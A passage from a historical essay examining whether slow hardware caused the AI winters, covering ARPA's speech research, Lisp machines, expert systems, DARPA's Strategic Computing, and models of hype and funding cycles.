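| Harpy | September 1976 | 5% semantic errors, 1,011-word task | about 30 million |
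| Hearsay-II | 1976 | 16% semantic errors, same vocabulary and simple grammar | 2–20 times as many as Harpy |

The sentence error rates of the first two systems are not directly comparable with the semantic error rates of the others, because a system can misidentify a word and still interpret the sentence correctly.

Hearsay-I followed the most promising interpretation first, which was quick but often led to errors. Dragon represented every permitted sentence as a path through a network and compared all the paths with the recording. This guaranteed the best match but took five to ten times as long. Harpy used Dragon's network but dropped most of the paths, keeping at each step only those that scored close to the best one, a method now called beam search. It could therefore recover from an early mistake without examining every path.

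Harpy used about a tenth of the computing that the planners had allowed. Processing a second of speech would have taken it about a third of a second on a 100-MIPS machine and at least half a minute on a PDP-10. Reddy's group also had a version running on a small PDP-11, with the network stored outside main memory. This version was about as fast and accurate as Harpy on the KA-10 model of the PDP-10. Another version ran faster than real time for several tasks on C.mmp, a machine that Carnegie Mellon had built from many minicomputers.

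This result favours McCarthy's side of the argument with Moravec. Harpy needed roughly as much computing as Dragon, so most of its advantage seems to have come from better design. Reddy blamed the slow progress of speech research on the number of possible designs. A builder faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which Reddy estimated gave between one million and 100 million combinations. Moravec could answer that faster computers would have let researchers test more designs, but Reddy's group found one that met the accuracy target within five years, on a computer no faster than the one Moravec was complaining about.

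### Why ARPA stopped funding speech

Reddy considered the programme a success and one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. Later histories often say that ARPA's managers felt misled, because Harpy could understand only sentences that fitted a grammar fixed in advance. The limitation was real, since Hearsay-II's semantic errors rose from 16% to 26% when the group gave it a more complex grammar. However, the 1971 targets had explicitly allowed an artificial grammar, so this complaint is a criticism of the targets.

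Reddy's claim is weaker on the requirement to handle many speakers. Harpy recognised men and women, but it relied on sound templates made for each speaker. In a simpler test with spoken digits, switching to general templates raised the word error rate from 2% to 7%. Using a telephone raised it to 11%, although the planners had excluded telephones from the start.

ARPA was already preparing to cut back its speech funding before anyone had demonstrated Harpy, so disappointment with the system cannot have first put that funding in doubt. At the workshop on 13 November 1975, ten months before the demonstration, Major Carlstrom of ARPA's computing office said that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He told the audience that the programme would end in another year and that ARPA would probably find it hard to keep spending as much on speech. He wanted to know what other agencies planned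 to contribute.

In the same remarks, Carlstrom said that researchers could now demonstrate things that had not been realistic before. He had a reason to praise the work, since he hoped others would help pay for it. But the difficulty he stated was money, and nothing in his opening remarks suggests that ARPA was stopping because computers were too slow.

ARPA also had advice that hardware would soon be less of an obstacle. Rein Turn's *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (1974), a Rand Corporation report for the agency, listed three problems with speech input: the large amount of digital processing, gaps in linguistic knowledge, and a lack of effective methods for analysing sound. Turn expected research and better digital technology to make spoken communication with computers economically attractive within a few years.

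ARPA had a forecast of cheaper hardware and, by September 1976, a program that needed only a tenth of the computing power ARPA had planned for. It still let the research programme lapse. If slow computers had been the deciding factor, it would have made sense to keep a small group working until the machines caught up.

Slow hardware may still have mattered indirectly. A system that takes half a minute to process a second of speech is of little use to a pilot, so Harpy may have attracted too few military customers to save the budget. A cheap 100-MIPS computer might have changed that. The minutes and reports cannot rule this out, because nobody in 1976 could offer the armed forces such a machine to see whether they wanted it.

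*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), by the veteran speech researchers Huang, Baker and Reddy, lists computing resources among the things the field lacked in 1976, along with large collections of recorded speech and better statistical methods. Reddy had predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years, but it took longer. The missing computing resources, data and methods explain why Harpy did not quickly become a product, but not why ARPA was already short of money for speech research in 1975.

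DARPA was sponsoring speech research again by the mid-1980s. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986) collects the proceedings of a workshop that DARPA sponsored in February 1986. Typical AI computers were hardly faster than in 1976, so the speed of individual machines does not explain why the funding returned. They were much cheaper, though, which might explain it, because lower prices made it easier to imagine speech systems in ordinary use.

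### Membership figures and the case against a first winter

The cuts to speech research and at Edinburgh do not show that AI as a whole declined. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh checks for a wider decline using the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership grew by more than a fifth a year on average between 1973 and 1978, slightly faster than before the supposed winter began.

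The growth of computing does not explain the increase, since the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also cites Google's record of how often phrases appear in English-language books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually remembered as a golden age for the field, then rose steadily through the 1970s.

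These figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about funding. Joining SIGART required no research grant, and its members included people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to their work. A book that mentions AI may also be attacking it, and several books published by then challenged whether AI was feasible.

Haigh argues that the troubles of a few elite laboratories dominate the history because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. This is plausible, but those laboratories had also received most of ARPA's money, so a severe cut at MIT and Stanford could have reduced total spending on AI even while thousands of people elsewhere were taking up the subject.

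Testing that possibility requires the laboratories' budgets from before and after 1974. Newell and Traub's *Research in Information Processing* gives the value of ARPA's contract with Carnegie Mellon as $5,474,100 from July 1970 to June 1973, or about $1.8 million a year. The contract paid for AI and speech research, but also for C.mmp and for work on programming and computer theory, so only part of the money went to AI.

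The contract began after Congress passed the 1969 restriction, so a leading laboratory could still obtain large sums from ARPA. But it ended six months before the conventional start of the winter, so it doesn't show whether support fell afterwards. Stanford's equipment list provides some evidence from the later period, since the laboratory was still expecting its new KL-10 nearly two years into the supposed winter.

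## Documents and market data from the late 1980s

Slow computers do little to explain the cuts of the 1970s. In the late 1980s, rapid improvement in hardware helped cause a collapse, because cheap general-purpose computers ruined the market for the special machines that AI companies were selling. Expert systems lost favour at about the same time, mainly because they took so much work to maintain. DARPA had bet that better hardware would make existing AI methods work, but it cut its AI budget while its new computers were succeeding.

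### The market for Lisp machines

Lisp was slow on conventional computers because a variable can hold a whole number at one moment and a list at the next, so the computer has to check data types even for a simple addition. Each check took extra instructions, which could make the addition several times slower. A Lisp machine stored a tag with every item in memory to mark its type. The processor checked the tags while it added, and discarded the result only if the types were wrong. The hardware also sped up garbage collection, the recovery of memory that a program no longer needs.

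Researchers at MIT built the first Lisp machine prototypes in the mid-1970s, and in 1980 two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), set out to sell the design. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis based on press reports and more than twenty interviews, traces both companies' histories. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each, and only 23 by the end of 1983. Sales then rose quickly. The thesis puts the whole market at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, although the figures come from different trade reports and may not count the same products. The sales below are calculated from each company's share of the 1986 market.

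| Maker | Share in 1986 | Approximate sales | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | $116 million | filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| LMI | 13% | $26 million | filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | $24 million | dropped its Lisp machine in 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | $18 million | closed its AI spin-off in 1989 |
| Others | 8% | $16 million | |

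The Lisp machine market took about six years to disappear, although histories usually date its collapse to 1987. LMI failed that year, and by then, according to Phillips, everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. But Symbolics was profitable again around 1989.

Symbolics had cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, halving it about every 3.3 years. That roughly matched the general fall in computing prices between 1975 and 1985, and the newer machines were also better. After 1985, the price of general-purpose computing fell much faster. Workstations from Sun Microsystems cost about half as much as a Symbolics machine and could also run Lisp, using software from companies such as Lucid. Lisp compilers for ordinary processors were improving too. If a compiler knows that a variable will always hold a whole number, it can leave out the type check, so special hardware saves much less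 time. Phillips reports that Symbolics still made a much better machine for programmers, but many buyers preferred to save the money.

With the price of computing halving every eleven months, as it did on Nordhaus's trend for 1985–1995, a specialist manufacturer had little time. Suppose that a Lisp machine starts out *k* times better value than a general-purpose computer, and that its maker neither improves it nor cuts its price. Its advantage is gone after

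11 × log₂ *k* months.

A fivefold advantage lasts about two years and a twofold advantage less than one. Symbolics would have had to release a much better machine every year or two, with far less research money than the large chip makers had. It had already struggled to keep to a schedule in 1982, when its 3600 model, due to ship in July, was still not available in November. By the late 1990s, a general-purpose DEC Alpha could emulate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as Symbolics's own chips had ever run.

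Texas Instruments also sold 400 machines to an MIT laboratory at prices its smaller rivals could not match. Symbolics offered a new model before it was ready to ship, so customers stopped ordering the old one. In 1986 the company signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. DARPA's research funding, which had supported much of the demand for AI products, shrank in the late 1980s. Tom Knight, one of the inventors of the Lisp machine, told Phillips that Symbolics badly needed better managers but would probably have struggled even with them.

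AI research declined less than sales of Lisp machines did, since a laboratory could buy a Sun for half the price and go on writing Lisp programs. The damage was mostly to the industry. Investors had put about $40 million into LMI and more than $70 million into Symbolics, and in the early 1990s most of them avoided anything called artificial intelligence.

### Expert systems and the cost of maintaining them

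To build an expert system, specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules, and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had led to it and went back to the expert.

The best-known example was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed plans for the factory. According to Communications of the ACM, the first release had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

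DEC could easily afford the 59 people who maintained its expert systems. Even at $100,000 a year each, they would have cost $5.9 million, about a seventh of the savings DEC claimed. The comparison is rough, because those savings came from only two of the systems the staff maintained, but it suggests that maintenance did not make XCON a bad investment. Maintenance was a bigger problem for companies with less to save. They had bought expert systems to depend less on scarce specialists, but then had to hire AI specialists, who were also scarce, to keep the systems running.

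A faster computer would have shortened the test runs but removed little of this cost, because someone would still have had to learn about each new product, write rules for it, and find out why they conflicted with the old ones. Moravec's examples from reading and speech suggest that a program with enough computing power might have learned the rules instead. DEC had plenty of past orders for such a program to learn from, but it could not have learned from them how to install a component that the company had just introduced.

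Phillips found other reasons customers gave up on expert systems. Many of the products were shells, which could apply rules but came with no knowledge of any particular business. Most were written in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and connecting them to a company's databases took a lot of extra work. Neuron Data, which used standard programming languages from the start, did better than competitors that switched late. These companies sold in the same years to customers with access to the same computers, so the difference is hard to blame on slow hardware.

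Hardware did hold back some applications. The founder of i2 Technologies, which sold factory-planning software, said that earlier computers could not cheaply work out how one change would affect an entire production process. Trilogy, founded in 1990, built essentially a general version of XCON for sales departments, and by then ordinary computers were fast and cheap enough to run it. But Trilogy had also learned from its predecessors' mistakes. It wrote its software in the widely used language C++, concentrated on particular industries, and sold consulting along with the product. It is therefore unclear how much the better computers contributed to its success.

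Market forecasts had been far too high. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985, and in 1986 analysts expected them to bring in $800 million by 1990. Forecasts for the entire AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was around $400 million. Even a company whose sales grew every year could ruin investors who had relied on the lowest of these forecasts.

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as ambitious research projects and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Haigh writes that database companies such as Oracle became hugely successful because their products became basic equipment for every large business. Database companies benefited from the same falling hardware prices as expert-system companies, but they sold products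 that ordinary companies could learn to use.

### DARPA's bet on better hardware

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to build intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before the historians finished, and never gave them full access to its records. They relied partly on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept in garages and attics.

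Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, believed chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. He expected better chips to lead to parallel computers that were finally powerful enough for AI. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for something it could see. The programme therefore promised three military applications: a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA also paid for new AI software, so it was not relying on hardware alone. But it started work on the applications at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible, so the builders had to use whatever technology they could buy.

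Strategic Computing received much less money than its managers wanted.

| Financial year | Planned or sought | Available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $142 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $124 million | $102.3 million |

The 1985 shortfall came largely from moving some of the work to President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The 1986 cuts were also unrelated to AI. Congress reduced military research spending and then passed a law to balance the federal budget, and because Reagan protected missile defence, other research lost more. Within Strategic Computing, the cuts fell mainly on hardware. The budget for new computer designs dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986 and to $20.7 million for 1987. The AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986, then rose to $22.9 million for 1987. DARPA was spending slightly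 more on this part of AI in 1987, when the second winter is supposed to have begun, than it had budgeted before the cuts. Total funding for the programme peaked at $132 million in 1988.

### The autonomous land vehicle

The self-driving vehicle is the best test of the bet because DARPA stated how much computing power it would need. The agency estimated that vision would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, between 250 and about 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million available in 1983. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

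In August 1984, the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract, worth $10.6 million over three and a half years. DARPA wanted a demonstration by the following May, so the company bought components already on sale. The vehicle was a diesel-powered box, ten feet high, on eight wheels. It carried a VICOM, a machine for processing video images, and several Intel computers that were essentially PCs.

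A video camera filmed the road ahead. The software found the road's edges, calculated points down the middle, and planned a path along them. It then compared this path with readings from a compass and sensors that measured distance travelled, and corrected the steering. The vehicle covered ground faster than its computers could process the pictures, so the software had to estimate part of the route.

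In May 1985, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle drove 1,016 metres along a paved road in 1,060 seconds, using computer vision to steer for 870 metres. It was hundreds of times faster than Moravec's Stanford Cart, although the Cart had the harder task of avoiding obstacles. By November, the vehicle had a laser scanner to measure distances and could drive around a sharp curve.

Outdoor light turned out to be a much bigger problem than anyone had expected. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface and confused the software. Shadows, repair patches and dirt dropped by other vehicles also misled it. The University of Maryland supplied one method after another for finding the road:

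- The first worked in the laboratory but sometimes indicated outdoors that the road had folded back under itself.
- A replacement assumed that the road was flat, and worked only where it was.
- A three-dimensional method coped with hills but failed on curves.
- A further method solved the problem with curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so Martin Marietta put it off until the second phase of the project.

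Only the last of these was clearly a shortage of computing power. A faster computer running the flat-road method would still have gone wrong on a hill. More power might have helped indirectly, by letting the engineers run several methods at once or test new ones more quickly. But Roland and Shiman describe a team that had little time for experiments because it was always preparing for the next demonstration. It ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration.

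The vehicle got better hardware in 1987, when Martin Marietta rebuilt it with a Sun workstation and a Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed for the programme. That summer the vehicle drove across open country, planning its own route from a digital map and steering around gullies and bushes. In November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, 4 more than DARPA required, and avoided plastic dustbins at up to 8 kilometres an hour.

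On 6 November, the day after this success, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met at the test site to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the work "too much demo-driven". He thought Martin Marietta was choosing existing techniques to get through the next demonstration instead of using the programme's new research. DARPA then dropped the targets and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for other researchers, few of whom wanted it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3–4 million a year. The army had no plans for robotic combat vehicles, and one officer complained that DARPA's vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

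The vehicle had just received faster computers and performed better than ever when DARPA gave up on it. There is no evidence in this account that the panel was tired of waiting for hardware.

Carnegie Mellon kept working on its own Navlab vehicles. The second drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely ignored. The third was a faculty member's Honda, controlled by an off-the-shelf notebook computer. By Moravec's figures, the personal computers and workstations of 1994 were more than 300 times slower than DARPA's lowest estimate of what its vehicle would need. Highway driving is a narrower task than crossing rough ground, and as late as 1991 the Carnegie Mellon researchers said no single vision system could handle every kind of road. Even so, the Navlab vehicles support McCarthy's view that better programs could achieve a good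 deal on modest computers.

### Why DARPA turned from AI to supercomputers

The large cuts to AI came after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. By 1989 the office's spending on AI and robotics had fallen from $47 million to less than $31 million. Its budget for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

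Unlike Lighthill and ARPA's speech managers, Schwartz did blame hardware in part. According to Roland and Shiman, he thought computers still lacked the power to run AI programs fast enough. But he was more worried that AI methods worked on small problems and failed on large ones. He compared the search for AI to rowing to the moon, because more spending by DARPA would not supply the missing ideas, just as more rowers would not help a boat get there.

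Schwartz preferred to fund whatever was already advancing, and in the late 1980s that was parallel computing. By 1988 the Connection Machine could sustain between 2 and 10 billion floating-point operations a second on large problems. This was close to DARPA's lower estimate of what the vehicle would need, though not in a machine of the size DARPA wanted. Schwartz moved money from AI and the applications into software for parallel computers and access to them, so progress in hardware drew funding away from AI.

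Roland and Shiman conclude that the new computing power did not solve the problem of machine intelligence as many researchers had hoped. Some people inside the programme blamed the budget cuts, which had delayed the parallel computers and reduced the number of researchers who could use them. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that the programme may have run into bottlenecks that no amount of money could have removed, because many of its goals were premature. This is plausible but hard to test, since it could mean that computers were still too slow, that researchers lacked the right methods, or both. The vehicle's troubles suggest that the methods were the bigger problem, at least for following a road.

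### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Strategic Computing received some of its funding because of fear of Japanese competition. In 1981 the Japanese government, universities and electronics companies began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and co-founder of several expert-system companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government spent heavily on expert systems. Britain started its Alvey programme partly in response to the Japanese project.

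The Japanese project designed special computers for logical inference, which faced the same competition from ordinary processors as Lisp machines did. The project strengthened Japanese computer research but fell well short of its goals. Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade.

Phillips draws on two books about Japanese computing, from 1987 and 1991, which attribute the project's difficulties to excessive expectations, the problems of setting up an unfamiliar kind of research centre, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm. Both books appeared before the project ended, so their accounts are incomplete. But they do not list slow hardware as a cause, and the project had set out to build its own fast machines.

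### Falling interest and the exceptions

In English-language books, the phrase "expert systems" peaked in the late 1980s, when it was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both phrases became much rarer during the 1990s, and "expert systems" declined faster. According to Communications of the ACM, mentions of "artificial intelligence" had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still dropping. Computing became vastly cheaper over the same period.

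These counts overstate the decline in research. Much of the work on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, because most people used "artificial intelligence" for programs based on rules and logic. The counts are better evidence that the label had lost its appeal.

Parts of Strategic Computing also did well, including speech recognition. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, although processing took about ten times as long as the speech itself. Harpy had handled a similar vocabulary in 1976 but needed sound templates for each speaker. Even Schwartz increased the budget for speech. Roland and Shiman attribute part of the progress to faster computers. Vision researchers in the same programme had access to some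 of the same new computers but made much less progress, so faster hardware seems to have helped most where the methods were already sound.

One of the programme's expert systems succeeded too. It monitored the readiness of the Pacific Fleet and helped to assign ships, and by 1987 it could do in 90 minutes work that took the headquarters staff 15 hours. The navy had set the requirements, tested each version with its own officers, and helped to pay for the work, whereas the army had done none of this for the land vehicle.

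AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM, so the downturn was not worldwide. Computers were improving in both South Korea and the United States, so hardware alone cannot explain why AI funding rose in South Korea while DARPA was cutting it in the United States.

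## Models of how expectations and funding rise and collapse

Funders can cut support for AI while computers and programs are improving, if they had expected more improvement. Some researchers worried about this before the second winter began. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on the danger at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

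### The 1984 panel

McDermott asked his audience to imagine a series of failures over the next five years, ending with a backlash in which nobody could get money for AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter". He thought even a milder version of his scenario was unlikely.

| What McDermott described | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to roll | The vehicle drove in 1985 and beat its speed target in November 1987, but DARPA gave up on it within six months |
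| Japan's Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and the government leaves computing | The project fell well short of its goals but strengthened Japanese computer research |
| Every start-up fails | The leading makers of Lisp machines went bankrupt, but some software companies did well |
| Texas Instruments and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991 |
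| Nobody can get money for AI | DARPA's computing office cut AI and robotics by about a third |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many worked under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition |

McDermott's scenario had the right direction and roughly the right date, but the real downturn was milder. Haigh therefore overstates the match when he writes in Communications of the ACM that the disaster was taking place "just as described" by the end of the decade. AI even gained ground in teaching. In 1991 the ACM's model curriculum listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computing student should cover, although it gave them only nine hours of lectures.

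The renaming had already begun in 1984. An audience member who worked in a four-person AI group at one of the fifty largest American companies said the group was replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to stop using "AI".

The panellists disagreed about how disappointment would turn into cuts. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the danger came from big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people to staff them, so he expected many of the groups to disappoint. Company presidents would then complain to officials far above ARPA's programme managers, and the government would lose interest too. Schank admitted that he had made exaggerated promises himself. When a colleague warned him about this ten years earlier, he had replied that he could deliver in ten years, but he now thought that fifty might not be enough.

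John McDermott, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would stop paying. He considered four things they might be wrong about: what AI programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes. In each case he expected people to correct their beliefs and carry on, as long as some of the systems were useful.

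Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among computer makers and expert-system companies. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow. When someone asked about the speech programme of the 1970s, he said he had heard that managers sacrificed it to newer projects, but that there was no chance of that happening again. Three years later, a new head of DARPA's computing office began moving money from AI to parallel computing.

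Schank therefore predicted the outcome better than Ohlander, but the recorded reasons for DARPA's cuts were budget pressure and a manager's doubts about AI methods, neither of which depended on complaints from company presidents.

### A model of the gap between promises and results

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State, another panellist, complained that people looked at a few working systems and assumed that more of the same would be enough. A simple model shows how this assumption can lead to a funding cut while everything is improving. The numbers below are invented.

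Suppose a funder scores AI programs for usefulness, and they start at 10 points and gain 2 points a year. Better methods add one of those points each year. Cheaper hardware adds the other, because the price of computing halves every two years and each halving adds 2 points.

In the year before the funding began, researchers raised the score from 4 to 10 by solving the easiest problems first. The funder takes this as the normal pace and expects another 6 points every year. It reviews the programme every three years and will accept a shortfall of up to 15 points.

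If expectations grow by *p* points a year and capability by *g*, the gap after *t* years is (*p* − *g*) × *t*. It exceeds the funder's tolerance *T* after

*T* ÷ (*p* − *g*) = 15 ÷ (6 − 2) = 3.75 years.

At the first review, in year 3, the programs score 16 and the funder expected 28. The 12-point shortfall is small enough that the funder keeps paying. In year 6 the programs score 22 and the funder expected 46, so the shortfall is 24 points and the funder stops paying. By then the programs are more than twice as useful as at the start, and computing costs an eighth as much.

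The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The hardware rates are Nordhaus's for the decades before and after 1985.

| Change | Yearly gain in capability | Yearly gain expected | Gap exceeds tolerance after | Funder cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 3.8 years | year 6 |
| Price of computing halves every 3.2 years (1975–1985) | 1.6 | 6 | 3.4 years | year 6 |
| Price of computing halves every 11 months (1985–1995) | 3.2 | 6 | 5.4 years | year 6 |
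| The same fast hardware, with promises raised in proportion | 3.2 | 9.6 | 2.3 years | year 3 |
| More modest promises | 2 | 4 | 7.5 years | year 9 |
| A review every year | 2 | 6 | 3.8 years | year 4 |

With fixed promises and a review every three years, the cut comes in year 6 at both the slowest and the fastest of Nordhaus's rates. Changing the promises or the review dates moves the cut by two or three years. Faster hardware can make the cut come earlier if people see the quicker progress and raise their promises in proportion.

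Hardware growth affects the timing of the cut in the model. With annual reviews, the fast hardware growth of 1985–1995 would delay the cut from year 4 to year 6, and if capability grew as fast as expectations, there would be no cut. Predicting the date also requires knowing what researchers had promised and when the funder planned to review their progress.

### Why enthusiasm can collapse suddenly

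The model above has a single funder with a fixed limit, but real funders also listen to one another. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) notes that researchers in science and technology studies examine hype as a social process as well as a set of wrong forecasts. Early hopes spread by word of mouth and in print, and people imitate others who seem confident.

*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) models part of this process as a queue. Favourable opinions about a new technology enter a shared pool at a steady rate, and a limited number of experts re-examine them in order of longest wait. An opinion that has waited less than a certain time returns to the pool, still favourable. After a longer wait, people have had time to discover the technology's faults, so the opinion turns sceptical and the experts discard it.

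For example, suppose that 10 new opinions arrive each month, the experts can examine 100 a month, and an opinion turns sceptical if it waits more than six months to be examined. At first the experts return every opinion to the pool, so the pool grows by 10 a month. After five years it holds 600 opinions, and any that join the queue from then on will wait more than six months. The experts reach these opinions half a year later and start discarding 100 a month. The pool takes five and a half years to reach 660 opinions and then loses about nine-tenths of them in less than seven months.

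The collapse in this example comes from the delay between forming an opinion and checking it. The technology never gets worse, and no bad news arrives from outside. Such a delay could help explain why enthusiasm for AI disappeared faster than it had grown, but Hashemi and colleagues did not fit their model to AI. The model also has no variable for how well the technology works, so it cannot show how much the result would have changed if the programs had been better.

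### The hype cycle and its tests

Hashemi and colleagues were trying to explain the hype cycle, a chart of expectations over time that the consulting firm Gartner uses to advise companies on new technologies. After a trigger, expectations for a technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise more slowly to a plateau of ordinary use. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included speech recognition, which people thought was almost ready but took decades longer to mature.

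There is little evidence that technologies usually follow the chart, although it resembles the history of AI. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined Gartner's treatment of 46 energy technologies between 2003 and 2009. For three of them, including tidal and solar power, it compared that treatment with counts of news articles and internet searches. The paper strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended basing it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could measure a technology's position on the chart. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports.

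The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Many become common without a crash. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a more favourable study by Kaivo-Oja, in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages. The two findings are hard to reconcile without a numerical definition of each stage, because two researchers can reasonably place the same technology in different stages.

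Whether AI fits the hype cycle also depends on what counts as a technology. AI as a whole has had at least two troughs and recovered from both, but the chart shows only one trough and recovery. Expert systems, if counted as a separate technology, had one peak and one trough, and the later recovery belonged mostly to neural networks. The critic Gerard points out that supporters of failed technologies like the hype cycle because it suggests that success must follow.

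Gartner's recent judgment of generative AI shows how hard it is to identify a peak in expectations as it happens. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* says that Gartner reported in June 2024 that the technology had already passed its peak. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked* describes a check against several kinds of public data, which indicated that generative AI's popularity was still growing.

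The hype cycle combines a curve of expectations with a curve of technical maturity, but it doesn't predict when expectations will fall, even for a technology that follows it exactly. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that researchers have only sketched how the two curves interact, and an explanation of the AI winters would need to account for that interaction.

### Economic models of booms and busts

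Economists have shown that rational investors can produce a boom and a crash. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (2023), each investor has some private information about a new technology and also watches what others do. If the technology is unproductive but the early information happens to be too favourable, investors reasonably copy one another, creating a boom that ends in a bust.

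*Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2024) explains waves of investment without assuming that investors hold mistaken beliefs. Investors in the model dislike uncertainty, but they become more optimistic about one innovation when they can invest in several uncertain projects at once. A wave therefore starts once there are enough innovative companies to choose from. The rush of AI start-ups in the early 1980s could have made each of them look like a better investment.

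A crash may also come when a growing market reaches a limit that nobody could foresee, as in *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes*. The Lisp machine market resembles this case because it ran out of new customers soon after its fastest growth.

These models allow for real technical progress. *Technology Shocks and Predictable Minsky Cycles* (L'Huillier, Phelan and Wieman, 2023) describes one in which large improvements in a new sector cause excitement about the whole economy, followed by a boom and a bust. If AI funding behaved this way, better hardware could have helped inflate the expectations that later collapsed.

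Funders can also cut a project that might still have succeeded. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) models a research project when nobody knows how long it will take or whether it can succeed. In the model, funding ends earlier than it should, whether or not the funder can observe how the entrepreneur uses the money.

In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) apply a model of this general kind to AI. Demand for a product grows towards the limit of its market. Supply satisfies some of the demand, the resulting sales attract investment, and investment increases supply. A single parameter sets how strongly supply and demand interact and how much investment follows. With their baseline values, a product on its own never takes off if this parameter is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and 0.005 the market stabilizes, and above 0.005 it goes through endless booms and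 busts.

They then link many technologies, so that growth in one enlarges the market for related ones. Irregular booms and busts now appear even at 0.001, if the technologies influence each other strongly enough. Each boom is generally bigger than the last, until demand collapses to zero. The potential market keeps growing throughout, so demand and investment can crash while opportunities improve, much as AI funding fell while computers got better. But this is partly an assumption, because the equations don't let the potential market shrink.

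### Press coverage of AI

Newspapers provide a long record of public attitudes, though not of what funders expected. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and rated its relevance, its optimism or pessimism about AI's future, and the hopes and fears it expressed.

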